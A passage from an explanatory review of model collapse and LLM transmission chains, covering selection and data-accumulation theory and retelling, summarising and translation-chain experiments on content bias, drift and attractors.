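3. The Public selects from the new model's output: p̂_t(x) = p_{t+1}(x) × H_P(x)
4. The Public's selections join the dataset from which the Owner selects next.

H is the factor by which selection changes an output's share. For a pool of K candidates it is the average value of

K × e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + the sum of e^r over the other K − 1 candidates)

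calculated with the Owner's reward for H_O and the Public's for H_P.

The long-run outcome depends on how much the Owner's favourite outputs (those with the highest reward) overlap with the Public's. If both have the same favourites, only those survive, in their original proportions. If they share a single favourite, it eventually becomes the only output. If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives. If they do not overlap, the Owner's preferences take priority under the theorem, and the outputs that survive are those among the Owner's favourites that the Public likes best.

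Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two parties' favourites differ, no process of this kind can simultaneously keep content that only one party favours, give both parties equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting distribution.

The proofs assume that rewards never change, that each model learns the selected distribution perfectly, and that the original human data shrink to a negligible share of the dataset. The result for parties with no shared favourites seems to need a further assumption, because selecting first does not by itself give the Owner an advantage. Suppose the Owner keeps type A twice as readily as type B, the Public keeps type B three times as readily as type A, both choose from large pools, and the next generation learns from what the Public kept. In each cycle the Owner doubles the odds of A and the Public divides them by three, so B takes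 over whichever party selects first. The Owner would have the advantage that the theorem describes if it could exclude outputs entirely or if its choices reached training more directly.

The experiments do not settle this. In a simulation with points on a plane, the output did converge on the part of the Owner's preferred region nearest the Public's. But the Owner kept 100 points out of at least 1,000 while the Public kept 50 out of 200, so the Owner's filter was also stricter. In a test with GPT-2, an early language model, the average sentence length settled at around four words, while the Public preferred five or six. The paper gives the Owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. If the first is correct, the average fell outside both parties' ranges.

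### What human data can prevent

Developers can limit collapse by accumulating data, which means keeping the original human data and every later batch of model output, or by mixing fresh human data into each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared accumulation with replacement for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each new batch replaces the last, the expected error after *n* generations is *n* times the error of the first model. If data accumulate, it is

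first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65 times the first error. The *i*-th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the pool when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/*i*² to the squared error.

They found the same contrast when they trained small language models from scratch on children's stories. Test error rose over the generations under replacement and stayed level or fell under accumulation. In image models, error still rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses tended to disappear from generated faces.

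Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a learner that estimates the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution from a pool of model output and real data, with no labels to tell them apart. Each round adds fresh real data, which makes up some fraction of the whole pool at that point. If the sum of these fractions over all rounds grows without limit, the estimates converge on the true values.

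With batches of equal size, the second factor shrinks roughly as 1/*t*. The sum of 1/*t* grows without limit, so even 1% real data per batch is enough for the error to approach zero eventually. If the real share also shrinks as 1/*t*, the sum stays finite and some error remains permanently. Convergence is slower than the best possible rate once model output exceeds half of each batch, and it becomes arbitrarily slow as that share approaches 100%.

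*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to contradict this. It proves that mixing real and synthetic data generally leaves extra error unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. But the two results concern different kinds of synthetic data. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, the synthetic data come from an estimate that improves as real data arrive. *Strong Model Collapse* covers any synthetic data whose distribution deviates from the real one, and a lasting deviation doesn't average out. A bias that every model in a chain shares is such a deviation.

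Taori and Hashimoto derived a limit on how far such a bias can grow. Each round adds *m* human samples and *k* model-labelled ones to the pool, and a trained model's bias exceeds that of its training data by at most δ. Suppose the pool's bias has settled at *b* above the human level. The model's bias is then at most *b* + δ, and since its labels make up k/(m + k) of new data,

b = (b + δ) × k/(m + k), which gives b = δk/m

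The model's own bias is therefore at most δ(m + k)/m above the human level. If δ is 2 percentage points, the limit is 4 points with equal numbers of human and model samples, and 20 points with nine model samples for every human one. Without fresh human samples, the bias can grow to the end of the scale. In the language experiments, toxicity and repetition grew, and they grew more when the model searched for the most probable continuation than when it sampled.

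Accumulating data slows the amplification caused by selection but does not stop it on its own. In the flattery example, suppose that each selected batch joins a pool that began with one human batch of the same size, and that each model reproduces the pool's proportions. After five generations, 26% of the pool is flattering, compared with 78% if each batch replaced the last. But the share passes one half after 27 generations and continues towards 100%, because every new batch is more flattering than the pool it joins.

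Fresh human data in every generation can hold the share below 100%. Ferbach and colleagues proved that with such mixing the output stays within a bounded distance of the human distribution, but also that the human distribution is no longer a resting point once selection acts on the synthetic part. In the flattery example, with human data that are 10% flattering and no accumulation, the chain settles at these levels:

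| Human share of each generation's data | Long-run share of flattering outputs |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 82% |
| None | 100% |

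## What language models keep when they retell stories

In a prompt chain no weights change and nobody filters the output, so whatever a story loses or gains comes from the model and its instructions. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, seem to have been the first to use such chains to look for content biases, tendencies to keep or add some kinds of content more than others. They used material from five earlier experiments with people to test whether ChatGPT would favour the same content as the human participants. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and used the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI replaced long ago.

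In four of the experiments, the researchers asked the chatbot to summarise a story and make it shorter, leaving out information if necessary. They then made the same request for the summary, and once more for the summary of that summary. They ran five of these three-step chains for each story.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield scored each summary by splitting the original story into short statements and recording which of them the summary still contained, regardless of wording. One of the two coded each output. A third person, who did not know the predictions, recoded the four story experiments, and the codings agreed closely (between 0.79 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The main results are differences between proportions. If summaries kept 30% of the negative events and 18% of the positive ones, the difference would be 0.12.

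| Material | Content expected to last | Compared with | Difference in proportion kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner party | Fits gender stereotypes | Contradicts them | 0.058 |
| Flight | Negative events | Positive events | 0.117 |
| Student life | Social | Non-social | 0.321 |
| Product reports | Threats | Other statements | 0.523 |
| Product reports | Other negative statements | Neutral statements | 0.070 |
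| Creation myths | Social, negative or biologically counterintuitive | All other coded types | 0.076 |

All six differences were statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but they varied widely in size, and some were easier than others to explain by factors other than content.

### The stories

The dinner-party story comes from a 2000 study by the psychologist Kashima. James has invited his boss to dinner, hoping for a promotion, and Sarah, a personal assistant, has promised to cook. Sarah goes out drinking with friends, and James vacuums, arranges flowers and whips the cream for dessert. Of the coded statements, 19 fit gender stereotypes and 16 contradict them, so a difference of 0.058 amounts to about one statement per summary. All six coded statements in the opening paragraph fit the stereotypes, so a model that kept openings better than later passages could produce the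 same result.

In the flight story, an 18-year-old gets an upgrade to business class, finds money on the ground, loses her way to the gate and ends up next to a man with a nasty cold. The story contains eight negative, eight positive and eight ambiguous events. Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues had already passed it along 92 chains of four people in *The sky is falling*. On average, ChatGPT's summaries kept about one more negative event than positive events.

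The third text is about Nancy, a student in Colorado. It describes the dry summers there, her search for a swimming pool with the help of an old man and a bus driver, a lecture she misses because her alarm clock broke, and her affair with a married professor, which leaves her pregnant. The passages on the climate and the missed lecture count as non-social, and those on the swimming pool and the affair count as social. Each of the four passages has 14 statements, so the difference of 0.321 corresponds to about nine of the 28 social statements.

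This effect is large, but the design of Acerbi and Stubbersfield's study encouraged it. In Mesoudi and colleagues' 2006 experiment with people, each passage had its own chain. Acerbi and Stubbersfield joined the passages into one text, so keeping more of one in a summary left less room for the others. Most human editors would also keep an affair and a pregnancy before the weather if they had to shorten that text.

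Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) commissioned the two creation myths, each about 850 words long, for *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*. The myths include biologically counterintuitive content, which breaks everyday expectations about living things, such as hairs from a man's chin turning into spiders. Acerbi and Stubbersfield pooled this content with social and negative content for their test. They found an advantage for the three types together, but any one of them could be responsible.

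Another weakness of the significance tests is that they allow for differences between chains and between steps, but not between individual statements. Berl and colleagues did allow for differences between statements when they analysed what people recalled, and found that they were large. The flight story has only eight negative and eight positive events, so a single event that nearly every summary kept could account for the whole difference between the two kinds. The tests are therefore much better evidence of what ChatGPT did with these particular stories than of what it does with negative or social content in general.

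### One warning on its way down a chain

The product reports used a different procedure, which makes it possible to follow a single statement from step to step. The model read a report on a product, such as a running shoe called Lancer, and a note that a friend wanted to buy it. It then chose the seven of the report's eight statements that were most important for the friend's decision. In the next step it chose six of those seven, and so on until three were left. Two of the eight statements were threats, two were negative in some other way (for example, that the shoe comes only in white), and four were neutral. Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran five chains for each of three products.

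One of the threats is that the shoe's strap can cause sprained ankles in activities other than running. The published averages are enough to reconstruct what happened to it. Over the five steps, the lists contain five statements on average. If both threats are always among them, the other six statements share three places, so they survive half the time on average. Negative statements had a lead of 0.070 over neutral ones, which puts neutral statements at 0.477. Threats, at 1, are then ahead of neutral statements by 0.523. This is exactly the figure that Acerbi and Stubbersfield report, so the model must have kept the threats in practically every list:

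| Statements in the list | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats among them | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of threats | 25% | 29% | 33% | 40% | 50% | 67% |

The ankle warning kept exactly the same wording as the list shrank from eight statements to three. Threats rose from a quarter of the list to two thirds, although no new threats were added.

The share rises at every step here because the design removes a statement at every step. In the story experiments, most of the change came with the first summary, and the next two steps largely repeated that summary. Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that a single summary is enough to produce these biases. Their story chains are therefore evidence that the bias appears at once and then holds roughly steady, rather than growing with each retelling.

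### Keeping, resolving and adding

The ankle warning is an example of retention bias, in which one kind of content outlasts another. Bias can also mean resolving an ambiguity in one direction or adding content that was not in the original. All three occurred in retellings of Bartlett's *War of the Ghosts*. People who retold the story dropped the contorted face, turned the black thing into the man's soul, and added a cry.

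In one ambiguous event in the flight story, a young man takes an old woman's bag. A retelling might keep this event but drop the shop sale that follows it, which is a matter of retention. It might turn the man into a thief or a helper, which resolves the ambiguity. Or it might have the woman scream, which is an addition. Researchers measure retention by counting the original negative events that remain, ambiguity resolution by counting the original ambiguous events that become negative, and addition by counting the negative events that have no counterpart in the original.

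Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured retention and, in the flight story, how ChatGPT resolved ambiguous events. It resolved them mostly negatively (the coefficient was 0.183). Some of the sentences arguably already lean that way. For example, someone who is "surprised by the condition of the toilet" probably found it dirty.

The researchers did not measure what models add to a story. They asked for shorter texts, which left little room for additions, and their coding recorded only what happened to statements in the original. Yet they expect the same biases to appear when models write new texts, which goes beyond their evidence. For example, a model could keep the bad news in every summary and still write a happy ending when asked to continue a story.

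The two effects can also reinforce each other along a chain. Once a retelling has made the man a thief, the next one starts with one more negative event, and negative events last longer. Bebbington and colleagues found that in human chains, the better the negative events survived, the more often the ambiguous ones turned negative.

### How closely the model matched people

Acerbi and Stubbersfield describe ChatGPT's biases as analogous to human ones. In each main comparison, the biases do run in the same direction, but the details differ in ways that matter for explaining their causes.

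In Kashima's human chains, people retained content that contradicted gender stereotypes better in the early steps, and stereotypical content was retained better only over the whole chain. ChatGPT favoured stereotypical content from the first summary. A single retelling would therefore have been enough to show the model's bias, but it would have suggested the opposite bias in people. The chain also mattered in the flight story, where people resolved the ambiguous events more negatively from one person to the next.

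People in Mesoudi's experiment passed on everyday social encounters as well as they passed on gossip. ChatGPT kept the gossip about an affair far better than the everyday story about a trip to a swimming pool, and this difference accounts for most of its apparent preference for social content. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the model may favour emotional, and perhaps negative, social content rather than social content in general.

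The models' result for threats looks closest to the human one. Washington University in St. Louis reported in *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior* that people would rather pass on information about danger than other negative information, even if the danger is extremely unlikely.

The human data on the creation myths came from single retellings rather than a chain. Berl and colleagues had 163 people listen to a recording of each story, play a memory game for about five minutes and then retell the story aloud. Participants recalled 14% of the statements. Biologically counterintuitive content had the largest advantage in recall, followed by negative, social and survival-related content. Acerbi and Stubbersfield put survival-related content in the comparison group, so they did not test whether the model shared the full human pattern.

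### What could cause the resemblance

Acerbi and Stubbersfield trace the biases to training text. People remember and share certain content more readily, so it accumulates in books and on the web, and a model trained on those sources reproduces the preference. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, concludes from this that the biases psychologists find in the laboratory must also exist in real-world culture, or the model could not have learned them.

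The argument holds only if such content is *overrepresented* in the training text, or at least in the summaries within it. In a manuscript version, Acerbi and Stubbersfield wrote that it probably makes up a disproportionate amount of the text. In the published article, they dropped that comparison and wrote that the results suggest such content is widespread in the training text. They did not measure the training text in either version. Positive events and weather reports are surely widespread too, but that did not make the model keep them.

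Even if the training-text account is right, the model may not share the human mechanism. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports a similar resemblance between models and people in logical reasoning, and concludes that training on enough human language can produce it without built-in human-specific mechanisms. Stubbersfield's (2022) review of the human experiments found that some content biases act mainly on attention and memory, and others on what people choose to share. ChatGPT had the whole story in its prompt each time, so forgetting cannot explain what it left out, and if a human bias comes from memory, the model's version must have a different immediate cause.

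The instruction is a serious alternative explanation. A good short summary of a story keeps the events that drive the plot, and these are often social or negative. In *The sky is falling* (Cognition and Culture, 2017), an online discussion of the flight experiment, Piers Kelly makes this point about the human participants. Kelly says that problems make for interesting plots, and that people might have behaved differently if they had believed the story was true. For the product reports, passing on the risk of injury rather than the range of colours is good advice to a friend.

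Acerbi and Stubbersfield doubt that their prompt alone produced the biases, but they did not test other wordings. They also state that a bias in a language model "can only be a product of its training material", which is hard to reconcile with their warning that slight changes in wording could alter the output unpredictably.

*From Storytelling to Facebook*, a study of chains of people, shows how to separate the effect of a detail's content from the effect of its role in the plot. The study used two versions of each story that differed in a single detail. In a report about a hospital outbreak, for example, the likely source was contaminated faeces in one version and something neutral in the other. Each version of each story went through 60 chains. If a language model kept the disgusting detail more often than the neutral one, the detail's position in the story and its role in the plot could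 not explain the difference.

ChatGPT may also have seen the stories before. All five human studies came out before 2022, the coded statements for the Nancy story are on a public website, and the training text included raw web pages. Familiarity might help a model reproduce a sentence, but it does not readily explain why the model would keep negative sentences more often than positive ones from the same page. Repeating the test with new stories of the same structure would be an easy way to find out whether familiarity affected the results.

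### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the five designs with a model from 2025 or 2026. At a conference in July 2025, Acerbi and Stubbersfield still presented the ChatGPT results from 2023. Their original article predicted that later models would show the same biases, because their training would be similar and because developers were unlikely to consider most of these biases, apart from gender stereotypes, harmful enough to remove.

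Related experiments test at most parts of this prediction. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) ran chains of 15 retellings under three prompts, one of which gave no instruction about accuracy. But it used GPT-3.5, another old model, and measured how close each text stayed to the original, not which content survived. Perez and colleagues mention an earlier study of chains in which models, unlike people, showed a strong bias towards factual information.

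The most recent evidence complicates the negativity result. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used Gemini 3.0 Flash, new texts, much longer chains and an instruction to pass on the important parts. Emotional intensity fell, especially for morally charged negative emotions. This does not directly contradict the flight experiment, because a summary can keep the fact that a passenger caught a cold but drop her annoyance about it. Such a summary would count as negative in a tally of events but score low on a scale of emotional intensity.

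## Where long retelling chains settle

Chains of three summaries showed which content ChatGPT tends to keep, but they were too short to show where a long chain ends up. Perez and colleagues ran chains of 50 retellings. One began with an angry message to a former friend, taken from a collection of social media comments. The writer, who served in Vietnam, complains of being falsely accused of lying and mocked about combat experience, and calls the friend an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard".

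After 50 retellings by GPT-3.5, the final text depended on the instruction. When the instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, the chain ended with a short, civil note that breaks off the friendship over the same grievances. With the instruction to take inspiration from the text, it ended with advice on empathy and authentic relationships. With the instruction to continue the text, it ended with a tribute to a dear friend who has died.

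The third instruction was to return only the new text, so each model passed on its continuation without the text it had read. The second model in the chain received only the details of the quarrel that the first continuation happened to repeat. A chain like this would drift away from its starting text even if the model had no strong preferences.

The 20 starting texts were ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Newer models have since overtaken all six. There were three instructions, and five runs of each combination of text, model and instruction produced 1,800 chains and 90,000 retellings. A classifier scored toxicity as the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is rude or disrespectful. Positivity was scored from −1 to 1 using a list of words with emotional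 ratings. Difficulty was an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs, based on sentence length and the share of long words. Length was the number of characters.

### Estimating an attractor from the two ends of a chain

Perez and colleagues calculate an attractor by fitting a straight line from initial to final scores. Suppose that texts with an initial positivity of −0.8 end at 0.2 on average, and texts that start at 0.8 end at 0.6. The gap shrinks from 1.6 to 0.4, so the line's slope is 0.25. The attractor is at 0.53, where the initial and final scores are equal, and its strength is one minus the slope, or 0.75.

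An attractor's strength depends on the length of the chain. If every retelling preserves 97% of the remaining distance to the attractor, 74% of the original distance is left after 10 retellings and 22% after 50. The same process therefore has a strength of 0.26 over 10 retellings and 0.78 over 50, although the attractor's position is the same in both. Strengths are comparable only between chains with the same number of steps.

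The calculation also assumes that a model treats machine-written text as it treated the human original. The model might instead make one large change at the first retelling and then copy the result. The two groups would then stay at 0.2 and 0.6, but the fitted line would still give an attractor at 0.53, which neither group reached. Comparing later generations with the first, as Perez and colleagues did separately, shows whether the chains kept changing after the first retelling.

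A strong attractor does not necessarily mean that texts end close to one value. With both Llama models, positivity split into two clusters. If half of all chains ended near −0.9 and half near 0.9 regardless of how they began, the slope would be 0, and the attractor would have a strength of 1 and a position of 0, even though hardly any texts ended near 0.

### Which chains felt the strongest pull

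Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. This is a weak result, because the definition only requires that differences between the starting texts shrink on average. The differences in strength are more informative:

| Stronger pull | Weaker pull | Difference in strength (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Rephrase | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Continue | Take inspiration | 0.08 to 0.28 |
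| Take inspiration | Rephrase | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Toxicity | Length | 0.24 to 0.47 |
| Toxicity | Positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.07 to 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | 0.05 to 0.33 |

Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero. Positivity changed little when models were told to rephrase, but rose under the two freer instructions. Positivity settled lower with the smaller Llama model than with four of the other five models, though this may be partly because many of its chains ended in the negative cluster.

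Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model, and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. Yet the statistical analysis found no reliable difference between models in the length at which texts settle. Its intervals for these differences are only about five characters wide, although the texts run to hundreds of characters. This suggests the analysis assumed in advance that any difference would be tiny. If so, the plots of the texts themselves are the better guide.

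To check that freedom explained the differences between instructions, Perez and colleagues told the smaller Llama model to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom produced stronger attractors for every property except length, since content can change radically without the text getting longer or shorter.

Perez and colleagues also compared two models trained to follow instructions with their base versions, which lacked that training. The instruction-trained versions settled on shorter but more difficult texts and pulled more strongly towards low toxicity. The levels at which toxicity and positivity settled were nearly the same in both versions. They suggest that developers may already have removed much toxic text from the original training data.

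### What the first output missed

In most combinations, the scores moved further from the first generation's as the chain went on. This happened more often under the freer instructions. Difficulty, for example, could change very little in one retelling but dramatically over many.

A ranking of models can also reverse. When the models took inspiration from one of the 20 starting texts, Mistral's first output was less toxic than the smaller Llama model's, but after nine generations Llama's texts were much less toxic than Mistral's. A developer who tested only single outputs would have picked Mistral for a job in which text passes through many models. This single example does not show how often such reversals happen.

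A Mistral chain that had to continue a text about making xiangqi, or Chinese chess, accessible to disabled players at first added only a few hashtags to each continuation. There were 12 in the thirteenth generation and 283 in the fourteenth. By the forty-fifth, the text consisted of hashtags with short descriptions. The chain collapsed even though no training changed the model's weights. Perez and colleagues removed such hashtags before their main analysis, so the attractors they report for Mistral do not reflect this behaviour.

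### One hundred retellings and then human readers

Ghafouri and Ferrara had Gemini 3.0 Flash share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent, 100 times in a row. They ran 100 of these chains for each text or combination of texts.

A 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries contained 26 tracked details. About two thirds of them disappeared within the first 20 retellings. After 100 retellings, 8.8 details remained on average, in a text of about 50 words. The town's name survived in every chain, but hedges and quotations usually vanished within three retellings.

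The results of another experiment looked more like an attractor. Ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners ranged from calling the sweeteners' benefits speculative to calling them a "mathematical fact". Their assertiveness scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, began between 2.4 and 7.2 and converged on about 4.4. The gap between the five more hedged versions and the five more assertive ones shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25. By Perez and colleagues' measure, that is a slope of about 0.08 and an attractor strength of 0.92.

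Ghafouri and Ferrara also passed posts announcing a change of job along retelling chains, each post expressing a different emotion. A language model then labelled each result with one of five emotions. After 100 steps, the label still matched the original emotion for 96% of the anxious posts, 94% of the angry ones and 89% of the joyful ones, but only 32% of the hopeful ones and 4% of the disgusted ones. The model labelled 61% of the originally disgusted posts as hopeful. Because it had to choose one of the five emotions, it could have given the same label to a nearly neutral text about starting a new job.

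They then recruited about 200 people for each of five studies. Participants read either an original or a text that had gone through the chain and one further rewrite for a human reader. Except for the quiz score, the figures are ratings from 1 to 7:

| Text | Question | Original | After the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library plan | Correct answers out of 4 | 3.24 | 1.69 |
| Library plan | Gives sufficient information | 3.49 | 2.86 |
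| Sweeteners, hedged | Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Sweeteners, assertive | Credible | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Data privacy | Presents multiple perspectives fairly | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| Controversial campus speaker | Presents both sides fairly | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Mildly emotional post | Feels genuine | 5.25 | 3.72 |
| Intensely emotional post | Feels genuine | 6.02 | 4.74 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. (For the original library article, the paper gives 3.49 correct answers in a table but 3.24, or 81%, in its main text.) Perceived fairness fell by 0.92 standard deviations for the privacy text and 1.78 for the text about the speaker. Genuineness fell by 0.97 and 0.87 standard deviations, respectively.

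Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that transmission makes text seem more credible and polished while stripping it of substance. The evidence for credibility comes from the sweetener texts, and the evidence for lost facts comes from the library article, whose readers noticed that information was missing. None of the reported ratings measured polish. No group both rated a text as more credible and was shown to have learned less from it. The original sweetener texts were also deliberately too hedged or too assertive, so readers who preferred the moderate version may have been showing good judgement.

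The drop in correct answers mostly reflects changes in the text. Only 1% of those who read the retold version could name the councilman who opposed the plan, which is unsurprising if his name had dropped out. No one read a version that had been retold only once, so the studies cannot show how much of the effect on readers depended on retelling the text 100 times rather than once.

### Translation there and back

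A model has less freedom to choose what to include when it translates a text than when it is asked for the important parts, because a faithful translation adds nothing and leaves nothing out. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 texts each from news articles, book summaries and film scripts, and instructed the models to preserve all of the meaning.

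One news item reported that a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, it was a bus that had been fined $50,000. The value of the car had become the amount of the fine, and this mistake could not be detected from the text in later translations. After 50 round trips, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation and there had been an explosion in the story. After 100, the compensation went to a small car.

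Mohamed and colleagues split each English version into individual claims and had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check each claim against the original. This method detects invented or altered claims but not omissions. Ghafouri and Ferrara's count of surviving details does detect omissions, but it doesn't show whether anything was invented.

Thai distorted the texts most for both models and all three kinds of text, while French, German and Dutch distorted them least. Mistral lost accuracy faster than Llama. On the news articles, the average slope of the accuracy score for Llama was −0.004 with French and −0.018 with Thai, and for Mistral it was −0.007 and −0.038. These slopes can be used to rank the chains, but they cannot be average losses per round over all 100 rounds, because losing 0.038 per round would add up to 3.8 on a scale of 0 to 1. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that Thai did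 worst because the models had seen less of it in training. Thai also differs more from English in script and grammar, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

With French, a chain alternating between Llama and Mistral distorted texts more than either model alone. With Thai, its distortion fell between theirs. Adding French to the mixed Thai chain barely changed the average slope, from −0.035 to −0.036. After ten rounds through both languages, only 6.3% of claims still matched the original, compared with 5.4% when Chinese and German were added. Both chains ended at 4%. But each round of the longer chain contained five translations instead of three, so the comparison does not show that greater language variety is itself harmful.

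A stricter prompt and a lower temperature reduced the damage in smaller tests with Llama on 30 news articles. The prompt forbade adding, omitting or changing any detail. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. With the temperature near zero, accuracy in the French chains dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1.0 it kept falling. This is expected because a model near zero temperature nearly always gives the same answer to the same input, so once a text comes back from a round trip unchanged, it will keep coming back unchanged.

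Chains that rephrased English texts also lost accuracy, and a mixture of three models lost it fastest. These measurements show how far a text has moved from its original. They do not establish an attractor, because two texts can both move far from their originals without becoming similar to each other.

### How much comes from the instruction

Perez and colleagues tested every instruction with every model, which allows a rough comparison of their effects. Changing the instruction from "rephrase" to "continue" raised the strength of attraction by about 0.32 (the midpoint of the interval in the table), while the largest difference between two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, was about 0.21. For the position of the positivity attractor, the largest difference was about 0.45 between models and 0.29 between instructions. This suggests that the instruction mattered more for how strongly chains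 were drawn to an attractor, and the model mattered more for how positive they ended up. However, the analysis assumed that an instruction has the same effect on every model, and for toxicity neither made much difference to the attractor's position, which was always close to zero.

The exact wording of an instruction seems to matter less than what it permits. With the smaller Llama model, five rewordings of each instruction gave similar attractors. Higher temperature strengthened the pull toward attractors when the model had to rephrase the text or take inspiration from it, but not when it had to continue the text. Perez and colleagues interpret temperature as another source of freedom, which would add little where the instruction already allows a lot.

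Ghafouri and Ferrara used one model and one instruction for all 100 steps, so most of their results cannot separate the model's effect from the instruction's. The model was told to give the important parts, which means leaving things out, so dropping a councilman's name is arguably compliance. The sweetener texts are harder to explain this way, because nothing in the instruction calls for softening strong claims or making hedged ones bolder, and the same instruction moved texts in both directions. That looks more like a tendency of the model, although confirming it would require running the same chains with other models and instructions.

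Their extra rewrite for human readers changes the instruction but keeps the model. After 100 steps between AI agents, the judge recognised 96% of the anxious posts as anxious. After one request to share the text with a human reader, it recognised only 27%, and most of the rest had become hopeful. The share of angry posts recognised as angry fell from 94% to 59%. The average number of details in the library article barely changed, from 8.7 to 8.8. One rewrite for a different audience therefore changed the anxious posts more than 100 retellings had, so it is risky to describe a model as having one attractor without naming the instruction.

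The translation chains point to a third source, limited ability. The prompt required complete fidelity, and a preference for buses or explosions is unlikely to explain the changes to the lorry driver's story. The weaker model made more mistakes, and both models made more in Thai. Such errors can accumulate in a chain even if the model has no bias towards the result.

### Whether a change of tone is a change of values

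No weights change in these chains, so without the text in its prompt, the fiftieth model would answer a moral question just as the first would. The values the text expresses can change, but a toxicity score measures them poorly because it can rate a polite recommendation of cruelty as less toxic than a rude defense of the victim. When GPT-3.5 rephrased the angry message 50 times, the insults disappeared, but the complaint and the decision to end the friendship remained.

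The disgusted posts are harder to interpret. They announced a job change in terms of moral condemnation, and by the end of the chain most were classified as hopeful. They may have lost their moral judgement as well as their tone, but the judge only classified emotions, so it could not distinguish posts that had dropped the condemnation from posts that expressed it calmly.

*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) measured separately whether articles contained a false claim and whether they endorsed it. Four recent models wrote articles from a mixture of true and false accounts of twelve factual matters, such as which rocket launched a spacecraft. After two rounds, each run split into two branches. In one, the models also read the previous round's articles, and in the other they read more outside material instead. Three rounds later, articles in the first branch contained the complete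 false claim 7.29 percentage points more often than those in the second, but endorsed it 8.33 points less often. The models were passing on the error as something people say, so whether the problem appeared to worsen or improve depended on which measure was used. The effects varied between claims and models, and the models received fresh outside material throughout, unlike in a pure retelling chain.

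Ghafouri and Ferrara came closer to testing values with two political texts, one about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family houses and one about the campus speaker. Each text contained two arguments in favour and two against. After 100 steps, the arguments in favour retained 19% of their key terms and those against 20%, so there was no general drift towards one side. Arguments they had classed as strong retained 25%, and weak ones 14%. However, the strong arguments came first and third in both texts and the weak ones second and fourth, so position may explain part of the difference.

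Retelling the speaker text did not measurably change human readers' overall view either. Support for hosting the speaker was 4.84 among those who read the original and 4.71 among those who read the retold version, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the second group rated safety as more important (4.43 against 4.00 on a five-point scale) and were less confident in their position.

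## Chains that learn from examples in the prompt

In a retelling chain, the model reworks the text it receives. A prompt can instead contain examples that follow an unstated rule, such as several combinations of objects and whether each one switched on a light. The model must work out the rule and write new examples that fit it. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model acts as a learner by using the examples in its prompt, without any training. The next generation learns only from the new examples.

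A chain of models that learn from examples in the prompt is a case of iterated learning, so the theory that chains drift towards the learner's prior should apply. Some researchers assume the theory holds and use chains to infer a model's prior. Others put a bias in the prompt and test whether it increases along the chain.

### Reading out what GPT-4 expects

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran experiments on GPT-4 that psychologists had already run with people. In one, the prompt gave a random man's current age, and GPT-4 predicted his lifespan. A program then drew a random number between 1 and the predicted lifespan, which became the man's age in the next prompt. This draw imitates meeting someone at an arbitrary point in his life.

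If GPT-4 samples its answers in proportion to their posterior probability, Griffiths and Kalish's theorem implies that the answers late in the chain are samples from its prior. Here, the prior is the distribution of lifespans the model would predict without being given anyone's age. The program produces the data, so the model contributes only the inference. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 predictions for each question, with the temperature set to 1 so that the answers were sampled randomly.

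In an earlier study, *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022), Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins checked such a result against the training text of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They repeatedly hid a random word in a sentence and let BERT replace it. After long chains, the frequency ranking of words in the resulting sentences had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking in the training text. GPT-4's training text is not public, so Zhu and Griffiths compared its answers with people's.

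The most elaborate comparison concerned causes. GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had an active gene without a certain protein, and how many of another 16 had one with it. It then estimated two strengths between 0 and 1: w₀ for background causes and w₁ for the protein. When the protein can only activate the gene, the two combine as

P(gene active with protein) = 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

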